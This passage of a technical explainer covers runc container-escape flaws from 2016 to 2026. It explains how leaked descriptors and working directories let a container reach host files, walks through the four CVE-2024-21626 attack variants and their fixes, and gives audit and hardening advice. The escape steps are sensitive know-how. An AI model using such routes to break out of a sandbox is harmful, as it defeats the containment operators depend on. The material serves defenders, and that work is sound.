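| memfd-bind | 4.21 ms | About 10 MB in total |
| runc-dmz | 4.25 ms | 8 KB to 1 MB per process |
| Overlayfs | 4.36 ms | None |
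| Full sealed copy | 13.0 ms | About 10 MB per process |

Sarai found the last result "a little suspect", because an earlier test had shown a much smaller percentage slowdown. In that test, creating and running a whole container took 13.7 ms without protection, 13.9 ms with overlayfs and 22.6 ms with a copy. The results are fairly consistent, since copying added about 9 ms in both tests. The percentage was larger in the later test because the rest of the work took only 4 ms.

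Another maintainer, rata, tested whether overlayfs would bring back the problem with systemd by running 100 containers on a Kubernetes cluster and repeatedly starting health checks inside them. With runc 1.1.14, which still used the bind mount, a background disk-monitoring service constantly used about 40% of a processor. The problem didn't appear with overlayfs.

rata also suggested Landlock, a kernel feature with which a process can restrict its own access to files. Sarai doubted that it could cover every route to /proc/self/exe without breaking programs in the container that use /proc legitimately. A contributor called l0kod replied some months later that Landlock already stops a process from inspecting others outside its sandbox, and that runc could deny itself and the container write access to the host's programs. runc has not adopted this.

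### What runc does now

runc's *Changelog* lists the overlayfs protection from version 1.2.0 onwards and the removal of memfd-bind in the first release candidate of 1.5.0, in March 2026. The developers considered memfd-bind obsolete by then and wrote that it had never been particularly useful. By June 2026 Dependabot (2026), a service that proposes software updates, was offering projects the finished version 1.5.0.

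The current version of runc uses overlayfs if it has enough privileges and the kernel supports it, which requires Linux 5.1 or later. Otherwise it makes a sealed copy in a memfd. If that fails, it uses O_TMPFILE, and as a last resort it creates an ordinary temporary file and deletes its name. Rootless containers generally still get the copy. Before runc treats its executable as a safe copy, it checks for a memfd with all the required seals. Being able to make this check is the advantage Sarai had described to Weimer.

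For most containers, then, current runc makes no private copy of its binary. Overlayfs passes reads on to the underlying file, so its view of runc shares cached pages with the host's binary. Sarai listed this sharing as an advantage in 2019 because it saves memory, but it also means that a kernel bug like Dirty Pipe could probably reach the host's runc again. The discussion of the 2024 change covers speed, memory and systemd, but not this risk.

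InfoQ (2026) places Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, two Linux flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, in the same broad class as Dirty Pipe. Im (2026) shows that Copy Fail allows a container escape through runc's older bind-mount design. It is not obvious that the overlayfs protection would have prevented this escape.

The choice of overlayfs is still defensible, because a private copy protects only the runc binary, and a bug of this kind threatens every file that a container can read and that the host or another container also uses. Im points out that containers built from the same image layers share cached pages, so an attacker could tamper with a neighbouring container without involving runc. Only a patched kernel, or a separate kernel for each container, removes that danger. For an operator who can't update kernels promptly, though, the slower copy would protect runc itself better.

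Sarai's preferred solution, a kernel that blocks attempts to reopen an executable for writing in this way, was still a prototype in February 2024. It would make both the copy and the overlayfs unnecessary, but Sarai noted in 2023 that runc would then lose the copy's protection against kernel bugs. All these methods protect only runc's own binary. The flaw that the maintainers disclosed in January 2024 let containers reach and overwrite other programs on the host through descriptors that runc had left open.

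## Setting the working directory: the 2024 leak, CVE-2024-21626

Rory McNamara of the security company Snyk found the third flaw in the week of 20 November 2023. Snyk published it and three flaws in BuildKit, the program Docker uses to build images, under the name "Leaky Vessels". According to Docker, the BuildKit flaws come from a race over shared caches, a clean-up step that could delete host files and a missing permission check, so they don't involve descriptors that runc left open.

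*Leaky Vessels* (Smith, 2024) gives the timeline. McNamara reported all four flaws to Docker on 11 December 2023, and the next day Docker asked for the runc flaw to be reported to runc's maintainers. The maintainers sent patches to vendors on 17 January 2024 and released runc 1.1.12 publicly on 31 January. By then, two of the maintainers, Li Fu Bang and Aleksa Sarai, had worked out three more versions of the attack.

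### How the working directory outlived the descriptor

In versions 1.0.0-rc93 through 1.1.11, runc opened the host's /sys/fs/cgroup, the directory it uses to manage containers' resource limits, without marking the descriptor close-on-exec. The runc init process therefore inherited the descriptor when runc started it. In 2016 runc had passed on its state directory deliberately, but this time the developers didn't know the descriptor was there.

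runc already had a safeguard against such accidents. Before runc init started the container's program, it marked its descriptors close-on-exec, apart from those meant for the container. This worked as intended, and according to runc's release notes for 1.1.12, the descriptor never leaked to the container's program. But runc init sets its working directory before it calls execve, and at that point the descriptor is still open:

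1. runc opens /sys/fs/cgroup on the host and starts runc init, which inherits the descriptor.
2. runc init enters the container, whose image becomes its root directory.
3. It changes to the working directory named in the container's configuration. If that path leads to the magic link for the leaked descriptor, runc init ends up in the host's /sys/fs/cgroup.
4. It calls execve. The kernel closes the descriptor, but the working directory is a separate reference to the same place, and the new program keeps it.

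The program can then use ".." to climb to the top of the host's file tree, as an attacker could from the state directory in 2016. McNamara (2024) notes in *Vulnerability* that the program usually has root access to the host's files, which is enough to let it run commands on the host.

Once pivot_root has replaced the root directory, changing the working directory through an ordinary path can't lead out of the container. The maintainers had assumed this was true of any change of working directory, but a magic link doesn't depend on the root directory. Opening the directory with O_PATH, as runc did, didn't prevent the escape either. That option gives a descriptor that identifies a file but can't be used to read or write it, and a path can still start from such a descriptor.

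McNamara describes the flaw as a mistake in the order of operations, because runc init entered the working directory before closing its host descriptors. Sarai calls the leak itself the core issue. The maintainers fixed the leak and added a check on the working directory. Either change would have stopped McNamara's attack, but fixing the leak removes only one descriptor, while the check also protects against leaked descriptors that nobody has noticed yet.

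An attacker also had to know the leaked descriptor's number, which can vary with the order in which runc opens files, but this was a small obstacle. *Another runc container breakout* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports that Mohit Gupta, who analysed the flaw, needed about four attempts to start a container in the right directory. runc's development branch had the same mistake but was not reliably exploitable, because the leaked descriptor's number happened to be so low that another descriptor replaced it when runc started runc init.

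### Four ways to use the leak

Naming the leaked descriptor as the working directory is an attack because Docker and Kubernetes let less trusted people supply parts of runc's configuration and the image it refers to. Someone who writes the whole configuration doesn't need the leak, since they could mount the host's entire file system in the container. An image can name an ordinary-looking path as its working directory and contain a symbolic link from that path to the descriptor, so the user who starts the container sees nothing unusual.

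The maintainers' full advisory, reproduced in OSV's *runc vulnerable to container breakout through process.cwd trickery and leaked fds*, distinguishes four variants:

| Variant | What has to happen | What the attacker gains | CVSS score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A user starts a container from the attacker's image | A program in the container with access to the host's files | 8.2 |
| 2 | The attacker controls a process in a container, and somebody uses runc exec there with a working directory the attacker can predict and replace | Access to the host's files through the new process | 7.2 |
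| 3a | A user starts a container from the attacker's image | The ability to overwrite a program on the host | 8.6 |
| 3b | The attacker controls a process in a container, and somebody uses runc exec to start a program the attacker can replace | The ability to overwrite a program on the host | 8.2 |

McNamara found variant 1. It also works while Docker is building an image, because build commands run in containers. A base image can contain instructions that take effect only when someone else builds on it, so a developer could trigger the attack without writing anything suspicious.

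Sarai adapted this attack to containers that are already running (variant 2). The attacker replaces a directory in the container with a symbolic link to the descriptor and waits. When an administrator runs runc exec with that directory as the working directory, the new process starts in the host's file system. Even if it runs a harmless program that never uses its working directory, the attacker's process can reach the host by following the new process's working-directory link under /proc. This works because execve has made the new process dumpable again.

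Variants 3a and 3b use the leaked descriptor to choose the program to run instead of the working directory. runc init starts a program through a path that begins at the descriptor, so a host program runs inside the container. The attacker can then overwrite that program's file through its /proc/PID/exe link, as in the 2019 attack. Li Fu Bang found this attack using malicious images, and Sarai extended it to runc exec.

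The 2019 attack could overwrite only the runc binary, which the maintainers had since protected. The 2024 variants could overwrite other programs on the host that this protection did not cover, such as the command shell. The altered program does nothing until somebody on the host runs it, but an administrator will probably start a shell before long.

### Why the scores are misleading

The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2024-21626 Detail*, rates the flaw as a whole at 8.6, the same score as variant 3a, but the maintainers thought variants 2 and 3b were "arguably more dangerous in practice".

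Their reason is that CVSS records only whether an attack needs someone other than the attacker to act, as all four variants do. Persuading a user to run a malicious image therefore counts the same as waiting for an administrator to run a routine command in an existing container. Variants 2 and 3b then score lower because the attacker must already control a process in the container.

This requirement does not protect many operators. A hosting service that gives each customer a container in effect gives them this starting point, and Sarai had such services in mind when adapting the attacks. Without the requirement, variant 3b would have scored 8.6, the same as 3a, because the two ratings are otherwise identical.

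Variant 2 would still have scored lower, because it has several conditions that 3b does not. By default, runc exec uses "/" as its working directory, and nobody can replace "/" with a symbolic link. The attack therefore works only if the command is run in another directory, as some harnesses do for an agent's commands, and the attacker works out which one. It also usually fails if the program being started is inside that directory. For example, if the working directory is /app and the program is /app/server, replacing /app with a link makes the program's path lead to the host too, where that file probably doesn't exist.

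Variant 3b needs only a program that the attacker can replace and that somebody will start. This could be almost any program in a container whose files the attacker controls.

Other parts of the ratings look too low as well. The scores for variants 1 and 2 are based on an attacker who can read and change the host's files but not disrupt the host, although the advisory also warns that every variant can lead to full control of it. If disruption is included, variant 1 also scores 8.6. The ratings are also based on a local attacker, but the maintainers consider the flaw critical for Docker and Kubernetes because anyone with permission to start an image can carry out the attack remotely. Changing only "local" to "network" in variant 1's original rating gives 9.3, above the CVSS threshold of 9.0 for critical.

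Docker's advisory said attackers could exploit the flaws only if a user built or ran something malicious. This describes variants 1 and 3a but not variants 2 and 3b, in which the image may be harmless and the attacker may have got into the container later, for instance through a bug in a web server. A customer who ran only trusted images could have wrongly concluded that patching wasn't urgent.

### The four fixes in runc 1.1.12

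Any one of the variants would have been easy to block. The maintainers wanted to block all four and also make future leaks harmless, so they added four separate fixes:

| Fix | Variants it stops on its own | Does it help against future leaks? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check that the working directory is inside the container | 1 and 2 | Yes |
| Close runc's internal descriptors just before execve | 3a and 3b | Yes |
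| Repair the leaks that made the attacks possible | All four | No |
| Mark all other descriptors close-on-exec before starting runc init | All four | Yes, unless runc init opens the descriptor itself or runc passes it on deliberately |

The advisory states what the first two fixes stop. The entries for the other two follow from how the attacks work, since every variant needs a leaked descriptor.

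#### Checking the working directory

After changing to the working directory, runc init now gets its path with the getcwd system call. If the directory is outside the process's root, the kernel puts "(unreachable)" in front of the path, and the standard libraries turn this into an error. runc init then stops and reports a possible escape attempt (Sarai, 2024, *init*).

This check is reliable because runc init makes it after entering the directory. If it checked the path beforehand, a process in the container could swap the directory for a link before runc init entered. Once runc init is inside, later changes to the path can't move it, because a working directory is a lasting reference, which is also why the attack worked.

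A small drawback of the fix is that runc init itself now needs getcwd. Two of runc's tests had used getcwd as an example of a call that a seccomp filter could block, so the patch had to switch them to a different one. If an operator's own filter blocks getcwd, some containers that used to start could presumably fail.

The check does not stop variants 3a and 3b. In both, the path to the program goes through the leaked descriptor, so the working directory can be an ordinary one inside the container.

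#### Closing descriptors before execve

The close-on-exec mark doesn't prevent variants 3a and 3b either, because the kernel has to find and open the requested program before it can discard the old one. The marked descriptors are still open during this lookup, so the program's path can lead through one of them. In 2016, Michael Crosby made runc init close one descriptor explicitly because execve closed it slightly too late. The 2024 patch does this for all of runc's internal descriptors.

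This was awkward in Go, the language in which most of runc is written. As Sarai (2024) explains in a second patch, titled *init*, Go programs normally handle files through objects that store a descriptor's number. If runc closes the descriptor without going through the object, the kernel may give the same number to another file, and any later operation on the object will silently read, write or close the wrong file. runc init therefore closes the descriptors at the last possible moment and must not do anything with files after that.

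runc also can't close every file descriptor. Go's own scheduler uses some of them, and the program crashes at random if they disappear. To recognise them, runc has to call a function that Go keeps for internal use. In a code comment, Sarai calls this unfortunate but says there is no other way to be sure, adding "Hopefully nothing blows up doing this". runc also leaves its log pipe open so that it can still report an error if execve fails. An attacker can't execute a pipe and has little control over what runc writes to it.

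The development branch needed this fix less at the time, because runc-dmz made an extra execve call that closed the marked descriptors before the kernel looked up the container's program. Later runc code no longer includes runc-dmz, but it still closes the descriptors explicitly.

On its own, this fix would have been less effective than it looks in the table. It blocks the route used by variants 3a and 3b, but an attacker could still use variant 1 or 2 to access the host's files as root and overwrite a program directly.

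#### Repairing the leaks

*cgroup* (Sarai, 2024) fixes the main leak with a small patch. It adds the missing O_CLOEXEC option where runc opens /sys/fs/cgroup, and wraps the descriptor in a Go file object so that Go closes it automatically if setup fails.

Sarai considered a stronger measure, opening a detached copy of the cgroup mount. A process that obtained a descriptor for that copy could not have climbed from it into the rest of the host's file tree. Sarai decided that the measure was probably not worth its effect on performance.

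runc also left two other files open by mistake, one in the code that looks for the default cgroup directory and the other in `runc update`, a command that changes a container's limits. The second was probably harmless, since that command doesn't start anything in the container. *Fix File to Close* (Jiang, 2024) adds the two missing lines. The change itself dates from 1 September 2023, almost three months before McNamara's discovery, and apparently went into the development branch as routine tidying. The maintainers copied it to the 1.1 series and labelled it as a fix for this vulnerability only when they understood what such leaks could do.

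#### Marking everything else

The last fix applies runc's close-on-exec safeguard at an earlier step too. Starting a container involves two relevant calls to execve. The first starts runc init, and the second, made by runc init, starts the container's program. runc already marked descriptors close-on-exec in time for the second call. It now also marks all its open descriptors, except standard input, output and error, before the first call, so that runc init doesn't inherit leaked descriptors.

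runc init still receives the descriptors it needs. Go makes duplicates of the ones that runc passes on deliberately, and a duplicate does not carry the mark. This is also the limit of the fix. It would not have prevented the 2016 flaw, because runc had passed on the state directory deliberately, and it doesn't affect anything that runc init opens for itself.

Other programs can use runc's code as a library, and some of their files may now get the mark unexpectedly. Sarai accepted this because he thought those files should have had it anyway.

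The maintainers also looked at crun, youki and LXC, and found no exploitable leaks but no equivalent set of defences either.

### Why runc cannot check the program instead

After changing directory, runc init regains control and can check the new working directory. It can't check the program the same way and refuse to start one that lies outside the container, because a successful execve replaces runc init with the new program and never returns.

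runc would have to check beforehand, and this fails for the reason it failed in 2019. The program that runc checks may be a script inside the container whose first line names an interpreter, and the path to that interpreter may lead through the leaked descriptor. runc would see an ordinary file in an ordinary place, and the kernel would then open the host's program.

Sarai replied on the oss-security mailing list that openat2 would not help against the new flaw, because its restrictions don't cover the additional files that the kernel's loaders open.

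Closing the descriptors avoids the problem whichever files the loaders open, because none of their paths can then lead to the host through a descriptor.

### A leak that came from a security improvement

In the same message, Sarai pointed out that runc's move to openat2 had caused one of the leaks. Sarai had developed openat2 partly in response to the 2019 flaw, and runc's *v1.0.0~rc93* release notes list its use as a way to improve the security of cgroup operations.

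Before this change, runc opened each cgroup file by its full path. With openat2, it opens /sys/fs/cgroup once, keeps the descriptor, and starts every later lookup from there. It also tells the kernel to reject any lookup that leaves the directory or follows a magic link. The developers marked each file opened this way close-on-exec, but overlooked the descriptor for the directory itself.

The restrictions did not limit the damage because they apply to each openat2 call, not to the descriptor. runc's own lookups could not leave /sys/fs/cgroup, but a lookup without them could start from the same descriptor and go anywhere.

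Kernels older than Linux 5.6 don't have openat2, so on them runc fell back to its previous method and never kept this descriptor. The maintainers still advised operators of these machines to upgrade, because runc had other leaks.

The move to openat2 was not necessarily a mistake, because using paths carries its own risk. An attacker can replace part of a path with a symbolic link after a program checks the path but before it uses it. *Path Safety “in the Trenches”* (Sarai, 2026) lists 14 vulnerabilities of this general kind in runc and other container software, two of them from 2025, and recommends that developers rely more on descriptors. *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) describes another, a low-severity flaw in which an image's /dev directory is a symbolic link.

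Descriptors largely prevent such attacks because they continue to refer to the same object. They can last longer than they should, but runc can control that risk with a few lines of code that mark or close all its descriptors, whereas developers have to get every path lookup right individually. The maintainers continued in this direction with the first release candidate of 1.5.0, in which runc began to use libpathrs by default. This library, written by Sarai, performs path lookups safely, and the developers plan to make it compulsory in 1.6.

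### What operators could do without the patch

The advisory offers workarounds for three of the variants:

- For variants 1 and 2, an operator can allow only "/" as a working directory, both when starting containers and when using runc exec.
- For variants 1 and 3a, an operator can run only trusted images.
- For variant 3b, there is no practical workaround. Any program that runc exec starts could be one that the attacker has replaced, so the only protection is never to use runc exec.

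Few operators could do without runc exec for long, because docker exec and many automated health checks depend on it. User namespaces and SELinux reduce what an attacker can do after an escape, but according to Sarai they don't reliably prevent the escape itself.

Snyk released two tools that detect attacks but don't block them. One watches running containers, and the other searches images and build instructions for suspicious working directories. Snyk also checked build files for popular public images, though not exhaustively, and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. This is some evidence that attackers had not used variants 1 and 3a, which need a malicious image. It is hardly any evidence for variants 2 and 3b, because an attacker who is already in a running container can make the necessary changes there without altering the published image.

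## Checking a runtime for leaked descriptors

Anyone who had listed runc init's open files at the right moment would have seen the descriptor behind the 2024 flaw. Such a list is easy to make, but it is harder to know when to make it, because the set of open descriptors changes several times between the host program that calls the runtime and the program that finally runs in the container.

### Four moments to inspect

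An audit should cover creating a container and joining one separately, since the 2016 leak affected only joins. The same four moments matter in both:

1. **Before the runtime starts, list what the calling program has open.** The caller may be Docker, Podman or an agent's harness. The runtime inherits every descriptor that lacks the close-on-exec mark.
2. **When the init stage starts, list what it has inherited.** It needs the standard streams, its connections to the runtime, and anything the caller handed over on purpose.
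3. **Just before the init stage sets the working directory, list everything again.** It has opened files of its own by now. No descriptor should lead to a host directory, whether or not it has the close-on-exec mark.
4. **After execve, list what the started program has.** This includes its working directory, root directory and executable as well as its descriptors.

In a container with an ordinary configuration, the 2024 leak was visible only in runc init, before the container's program started. By the time the program was running, the kernel had closed the leaked descriptor and the working directory was where it should be, so checking only the running program would have missed the flaw.

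It is also easy to overlook descriptors that the runtime inherits from the program that calls it. According to the runc maintainers' advisory in OSV, crun and youki in January 2024 left any inherited descriptors open until they executed the container's program. A small mistake in the caller could therefore have made the 2024 attacks possible, even though the runtime leaked nothing useful to an attacker.

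The init stage usually lasts a fraction of a second, so a reviewer needs a test build that pauses or logs the listing at the second and third moments. Sagie Dulce used a paused runc to test the 2016 flaw. Any separate process that reads the listing should run as root on the host, because the dumpable flag blocks less privileged processes.

The reviewer should also make some operations fail on purpose. In version 1.4.1, runc's developers fixed several descriptor leaks that occurred only when an operation failed. Such leaks matter most in a program that uses runc's code as a library, because the program may keep running after one container fails to start and then start another.

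A single audit soon goes out of date, so the check belongs in the runtime's automated tests. The 2024 leak, for example, arrived with a change meant to improve security. In version 1.3.4, runc's developers added tests for leaked descriptors that they meant to be as comprehensive as possible.

### Reading a listing

The directory /proc/PID/fd contains one magic link for each open descriptor. The listing below is invented, but shows roughly what a reviewer might have found in a leaking runc init just before it set the working directory:

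| Descriptor | Leads to | Close-on-exec | How to read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | /dev/null | No | Standard input, expected |
| 1 | pipe:[52110] | No | Standard output, expected |
| 2 | pipe:[52111] | No | Standard error, expected |
| 3 | socket:[52114] | Yes | Connection to the runtime, expected |
| 4 | pipe:[52115] | Yes | Log messages, expected |
| 5 | anon_inode:[eventpoll] | Yes | Go's scheduler, expected in a Go program |
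| 7 | /sys/fs/cgroup | Yes | A host directory, not expected |

Descriptor 7 is the problem, despite its close-on-exec mark, because runc init sets the working directory before execve.

A container usually has its own /sys/fs/cgroup, so the name alone doesn't prove that the directory belongs to the host. The reviewer can get the directory's mount ID from /proc/PID/fdinfo/7 and look for it in /proc/PID/mountinfo, which lists the mounts the process can see. If it isn't there, the descriptor leads outside the process's mount namespace. Such a descriptor isn't always a leak, because newer versions of runc deliberately leave some mounts unattached, but the reviewer should be able to explain each one.

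The standard streams are also worth checking, because the runtime leaves them open for the container's program. If the caller connected standard output to a log file on the host, the program receives a descriptor for that file and may be able to reopen it with wider rights. The damage is limited to that file. An unexplained socket could be worse if it connects to a privileged service that accepts commands.

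### What each defence misses

runc 1.1.12 combined several general defences, and each has a gap that another one covers:

| Defence | What it misses |
| --- | --- |
| Mark each descriptor close-on-exec when opening it | Any descriptor a developer forgets, and duplicates, which don't inherit the mark |
| Mark all descriptors at once before starting the init stage | Descriptors that the init stage opens later or that the runtime passes on deliberately |
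| Close all descriptors just before the final execve | A working directory that already leads to the host |
| Check the working directory after setting it | A host program started through a leaked descriptor |

The advisory recommends the system call close_range for marking all descriptors at once, since it acts on a range of descriptor numbers. Linux has had the call since version 5.9, and the option to mark descriptors instead of closing them since 5.11. Without close_range, a program has to list /proc/self/fd and handle each descriptor in turn. According to CS50's *close_range*, a copy of the call's manual page, close_range is much faster and doesn't need /proc.

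In Debian's source for runc 1.3.3, *utils_unix.go* uses the `close_range` system call to mark descriptors close-on-exec. runc first tries the call on a temporary copy of descriptor 0, so that a failure does no harm. If that works, runc marks every descriptor from 3 upwards in one call. Otherwise, it goes through the list of open descriptors under /proc and marks them one at a time.

Marking descriptors close-on-exec only helps if the process calls execve before it enters the container. runc does this when it starts runc init as a new program. LXC doesn't re-execute itself this way, so the runc maintainers concluded that LXC couldn't use this option.

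None of these defences removes a descriptor that is deliberately passed to the container's program. runc lets its caller pass extra files, and Sarai's 2024 patch shows that when runc closes descriptors at the end, it starts above the descriptor numbers of those files. A reviewer has to check whether the program needs each one.

The maintainers advised other runtimes to add at least the working-directory check and to consider close_range. The check is a sensible minimum because it takes a few lines of code and works whatever the source of the leak. But a runtime that has only this check is still exposed to half of the 2024 variants if it leaks a descriptor to a host directory.

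### Why runc depends on Go's internals

A C program can close every descriptor above the standard streams with one call to close_range. runc can't do this in its final step because it has to keep open the descriptors that Go's scheduler uses with epoll, a Linux facility for waiting on many files and connections at once.

runc lists its descriptors under /proc and closes them one at a time. It identifies the scheduler's descriptors by calling a private Go function through go:linkname, a compiler instruction that gives one part of a program access to a private function in another. This is fragile because Go's developers can change private functions at any time.

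Sarai argued on the oss-sec mailing list in February 2024 that closing every unneeded descriptor was the only complete defence against the variants that use execve. The scheduler's descriptors are an acceptable exception because nobody can execute them and they give an attacker nothing useful. The original patch also left runc's log pipe open, but Debian's copy of the code shows that the developers had removed that exception by version 1.3.3. The *package utils* documentation for a later version of runc still lists both the function that marks descriptors and the one that closes them.

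Go also causes trouble by rearranging descriptors when a program starts a child process, so that the child receives them under the expected numbers. In *fix an error caused by fd reuse race when starting runc init*, lifubang (2024) describes what happened when the descriptor for runc's protected executable had a low number. Go could move it or put another file in its place, so the path runc was about to execute led to the wrong file. The result was only a "permission denied" error and a container that didn't start, but a reviewer of a runtime written in Go should not assume that a descriptor keeps its number from one stage to the next.

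### How crun, youki and LXC have changed

When the maintainers examined three other runtimes in January 2024, they found no way to exploit any of them, but not always for reassuring reasons:

- **crun 1.12** leaked no useful descriptors. However, it didn't make sure that all of them had the close-on-exec mark, and it didn't check the working directory.
- **youki 0.3.1** had the same two gaps and did leak a host directory. That directory happened to be the one that became the container's root, so it led nowhere new. The maintainers called this "pure luck".
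- **LXC 5.0.3** seemed to leak nothing useful. Its code had comments about the danger of leaks in lxc-attach, the command that had leaked in 2016, and closed many files automatically. It had no general safeguard against leaks when it set the working directory, and no check afterwards.

crun changed the most clearly. In version 1.14.1, crun's developers added a check that the working directory is still inside the container, and made crun try to close all files before it executes the container's program. These correspond to two of runc's four fixes, and together they cover all four variants of the 2024 attack.

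youki's developers responded on the day of the disclosure. The project's changelog, *v0.3.3* (2024), lists a change in version 0.3.2 that addresses runc's advisory, but doesn't describe it. An operator who relies on youki should look at the code to see which of the defences it has.

The evidence for LXC is weaker. Release notes from its developer, the Linux Containers project, list an April 2024 fix that stops LXC from overwriting descriptors while it preserves namespaces. The fix is useful, but it is not one of the defences the runc maintainers had recommended. A reviewer should still test which descriptors are open when LXC sets the working directory.

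### Flaws that leave nothing to list

A runtime can pass this audit and still let a container reach the host. In November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three flaws that let an attacker redirect a path so that runc opened or mounted the wrong file. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes all three as ways to bypass runc's restrictions on writing to files under /proc. Some of those files control the host's kernel, so being able to write to them can be enough to escape the container.

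To hide files from a container, runc mounts /dev/null over them. In CVE-2025-31133, an attacker replaces /dev/null with a symbolic link at the right moment, so runc mounts the link's target instead and the container can write to it. CVE-2025-52565 is similar, but involves the terminal device that runc mounts at /dev/console.

CVE-2025-52881 affects runc's writes to /proc, such as the one that sets a container's AppArmor or SELinux label. OSV's *runc container escape and denial of service due to arbitrary write gadgets* (2025) explains that an attacker can redirect such a write by running a second container that shares mounts with the first and changes them while runc is working. The attacker can set this up with an ordinary Dockerfile.

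This attack grew out of a 2019 flaw that let attackers make runc write the label to a dummy file outside /proc. The maintainers responded by checking that the file was in /proc. The 2025 attack passes that check by redirecting the write to a different file in /proc. If that file ignores the write, the container starts without its label. Writing to a more dangerous file can crash the host or let the attacker run commands there as root. The maintainers knew about this weakness and had discussed it at conferences, but two researchers reported it before the full fix was ready.

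Listing descriptors would probably not have revealed any of these flaws. In the redirected write, runc has the wrong file open only for a moment, and only if an attacker wins the race, so every entry in the list looks correct in a test without an attacker.

CVE-2026-41579, from June 2026, doesn't require a race. If an image's /dev directory was a symbolic link, runc followed it to a directory on the host while setting up the container's devices. There it could delete a file called ptmx or create any of six fixed links. Sarai scored the flaw at 3.3 out of 10 because the ptmx files found on every system could not be deleted and the six links were of little use to an attacker. Docker users were not affected because Docker hides the malicious link by putting a read-only layer over the image. Podman and containerd, another widely used container manager, don't do this. crun had a somewhat similar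 flaw, CVE-2026-47766.

The other runtimes also had problems with redirected paths in November 2025. youki's developers fixed two flaws in version 0.5.7 that closely match runc's. One came from the same weak check. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-62596* (2025), youki verified only that the file was somewhere in /proc. The runc maintainers expected crun to need a similar fix.

To find such flaws, a reviewer has to read the code and check every operation that takes a path. In a January 2026 talk, Sarai distinguished two standards for these operations. For most files, the lookup only has to stay inside the container's root. For files under /proc, the runtime must reach exactly the file it intended, because another file in /proc can be harmful or useless.

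### Safer paths mean more descriptors

Sarai's library libpathrs implements both standards. For ordinary files, the program opens the container's root directory once, and the library uses openat2 to perform each lookup from that descriptor. On older kernels, the library walks the path one component at a time and checks the result. For /proc, the library can create a private copy that isn't attached to any directory, so a container can't mount anything over its entries. libpathrs is written in Rust, but programs in C, Go and Python can use it. runc's 2025 patches relied on pathrs-lite, a smaller version in Go.

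With this approach, the runtime has more objects open, including some on the host, and each could leak. Since version 1.5.0-rc.2, runc has opened the container's root directory in advance and used that descriptor for most operations on it. Version 1.4.2 changed runc to close the sources of host mounts earlier, partly because containers with many mounts could reach the limit on open files.

The developers also fixed "various file descriptor leaks" in version 1.3.4, the first release in its series after the November 2025 patches, and leaks on error paths in 1.4.1. The release notes don't link these leaks to the new path code or describe them as vulnerabilities, but the 2024 flaw also began as an ordinary leak.

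LXC uses the host's /proc for all such operations, whereas runc uses the container's. A container can't tamper with the host's /proc, so the runc maintainers thought LXC was probably safe from CVE-2025-52881. They still use the container's because a leaked descriptor for the host's /proc would allow an attack like the ones on runc and LXC in 2016. A reviewer should therefore find out which /proc a runtime uses, then check for redirected writes if it uses the container's or for leaked descriptors if it uses the host's.

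### When closing descriptors failed

The November 2025 patches also changed how runc finds the descriptors it closes before execve. Since 2024, runc had found them by opening a directory under /proc by its ordinary path. An attacker who could redirect other lookups in /proc might redirect this one too, so the maintainers switched to a safer method, but it didn't work on some systems.

Red Hat's *unable to start container process* describes a user on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8.10 who could neither restart a container nor run a command in an existing one. runc reported an error while closing its descriptors because the openat2 call was "not implemented". The library is supposed to work without openat2, but in this case runc stopped.

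In a second case, on Red Hat's *rhel-9.6.z*, Kubernetes pods (groups of containers that run together) failed to start every time if their containers shared a process list. The system had openat2, but the kernel returned "operation not permitted" for the lookup. The logs date from 18 November 2025, less than two weeks after the disclosure. The affected package was an older runc version to which Red Hat had added the security patches.

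runc was right to stop in these cases. If it had ignored the error and started the program anyway, it would have silently lost its protection against two of the 2024 variants. But the people affected had a strong reason to go back to the unpatched version, which would have exposed them to the new flaws. In another bug report, Red Hat notes that customers were running into problems with versions that had only the security patches, and names runc 1.2.9, 1.3.4 and 1.4.0 as the releases that contain both the patches and the repairs.

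The failures also show that runc's dependence on Go can cause problems. A runtime that didn't need to keep any descriptors open could have closed them all with close_range, which doesn't need /proc. A reviewer of runc should test the closing step on every kernel that operators use, including in unusual arrangements such as shared process lists.

### What the kernel still allows

In early 2024, Sarai had a prototype of the kernel restriction on reopening files through magic links. Sarai's January 2026 list of kernel changes still to be done included a way to make openat2 reject ".." and a complete ban on mounting anything over a magic link, but not the restriction on reopening files.

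Most of that ban has been in place since Linux 6.12. It makes it harder to mislead a runtime by covering a real magic link with a false one, but it doesn't limit what a process can do with the real link. A reviewer who finds a read-only descriptor for a host file should therefore assume that root in the container can reopen it for writing, unless a user namespace, a read-only mount or a security module prevents it.

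## Limiting the damage: container settings and patching

runc has had three of these flaws in eight years, and an operator has little chance of finding the next one before it becomes public. The operator can still choose settings that make a leaked reference less useful, and can make sure that each fix reaches the runtime that actually starts the containers.

The table shows how seven settings affect each flaw in an unpatched runc. "Hindered" means the setting stops some versions of the attack or limits what the attacker gains. "Not tested" means the advisories and vendors' statements contain no verdict on the setting's effect.

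| Setting | CVE-2016-9962 | CVE-2019-5736 | CVE-2024-21626 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User namespace | Not tested | Blocked, if only the host's root can write to runc | Hindered |
| SELinux, active for containers | Hindered | Blocked | Hindered |
| AppArmor, default profile | Not tested | No effect | Not tested |
| Docker's default seccomp filter and capabilities | Hindered | No effect | No effect |
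| Non-root user in the container | Blocked | Blocked | Not tested |
| Read-only host binary | Not tested | Blocked | Not tested |
| Trusted images only | Hindered | Hindered | Hindered |

User namespaces and SELinux help most against an unknown leak, because both limit what a container can do with a host reference it already has.

### User namespaces

Even with a user namespace, an attacker can start from a leaked descriptor for a host directory and try to open files from there. But the kernel checks permissions each time, and it treats the container's root as an unprivileged user who owns nothing on the host.

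Kubernetes (2024) demonstrates an exploit of the 2024 flaw that works in an ordinary pod but does far less damage in a pod with its own user namespace. In the second case, the attacker has only the rights that a file grants to "others", meaning users who are neither its owner nor in its group. On a typical Linux host, the attacker can then read most programs and many configuration files, but can't read password hashes or change programs. Kubernetes also gives each pod its own range of user IDs, so an escaped process has only the rights of "others" on other pods' files too.

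A user namespace doesn't affect access that the kernel has already granted. If the runtime leaked a descriptor for a host file opened for writing, the container could write to that file without a new permission check. None of the three runc flaws leaked such a descriptor. The 2016 flaw leaked a descriptor for a directory, so a user namespace would probably have limited the damage then too, although this reasoning doesn't cover an attacker who takes control of the joining process through ptrace.

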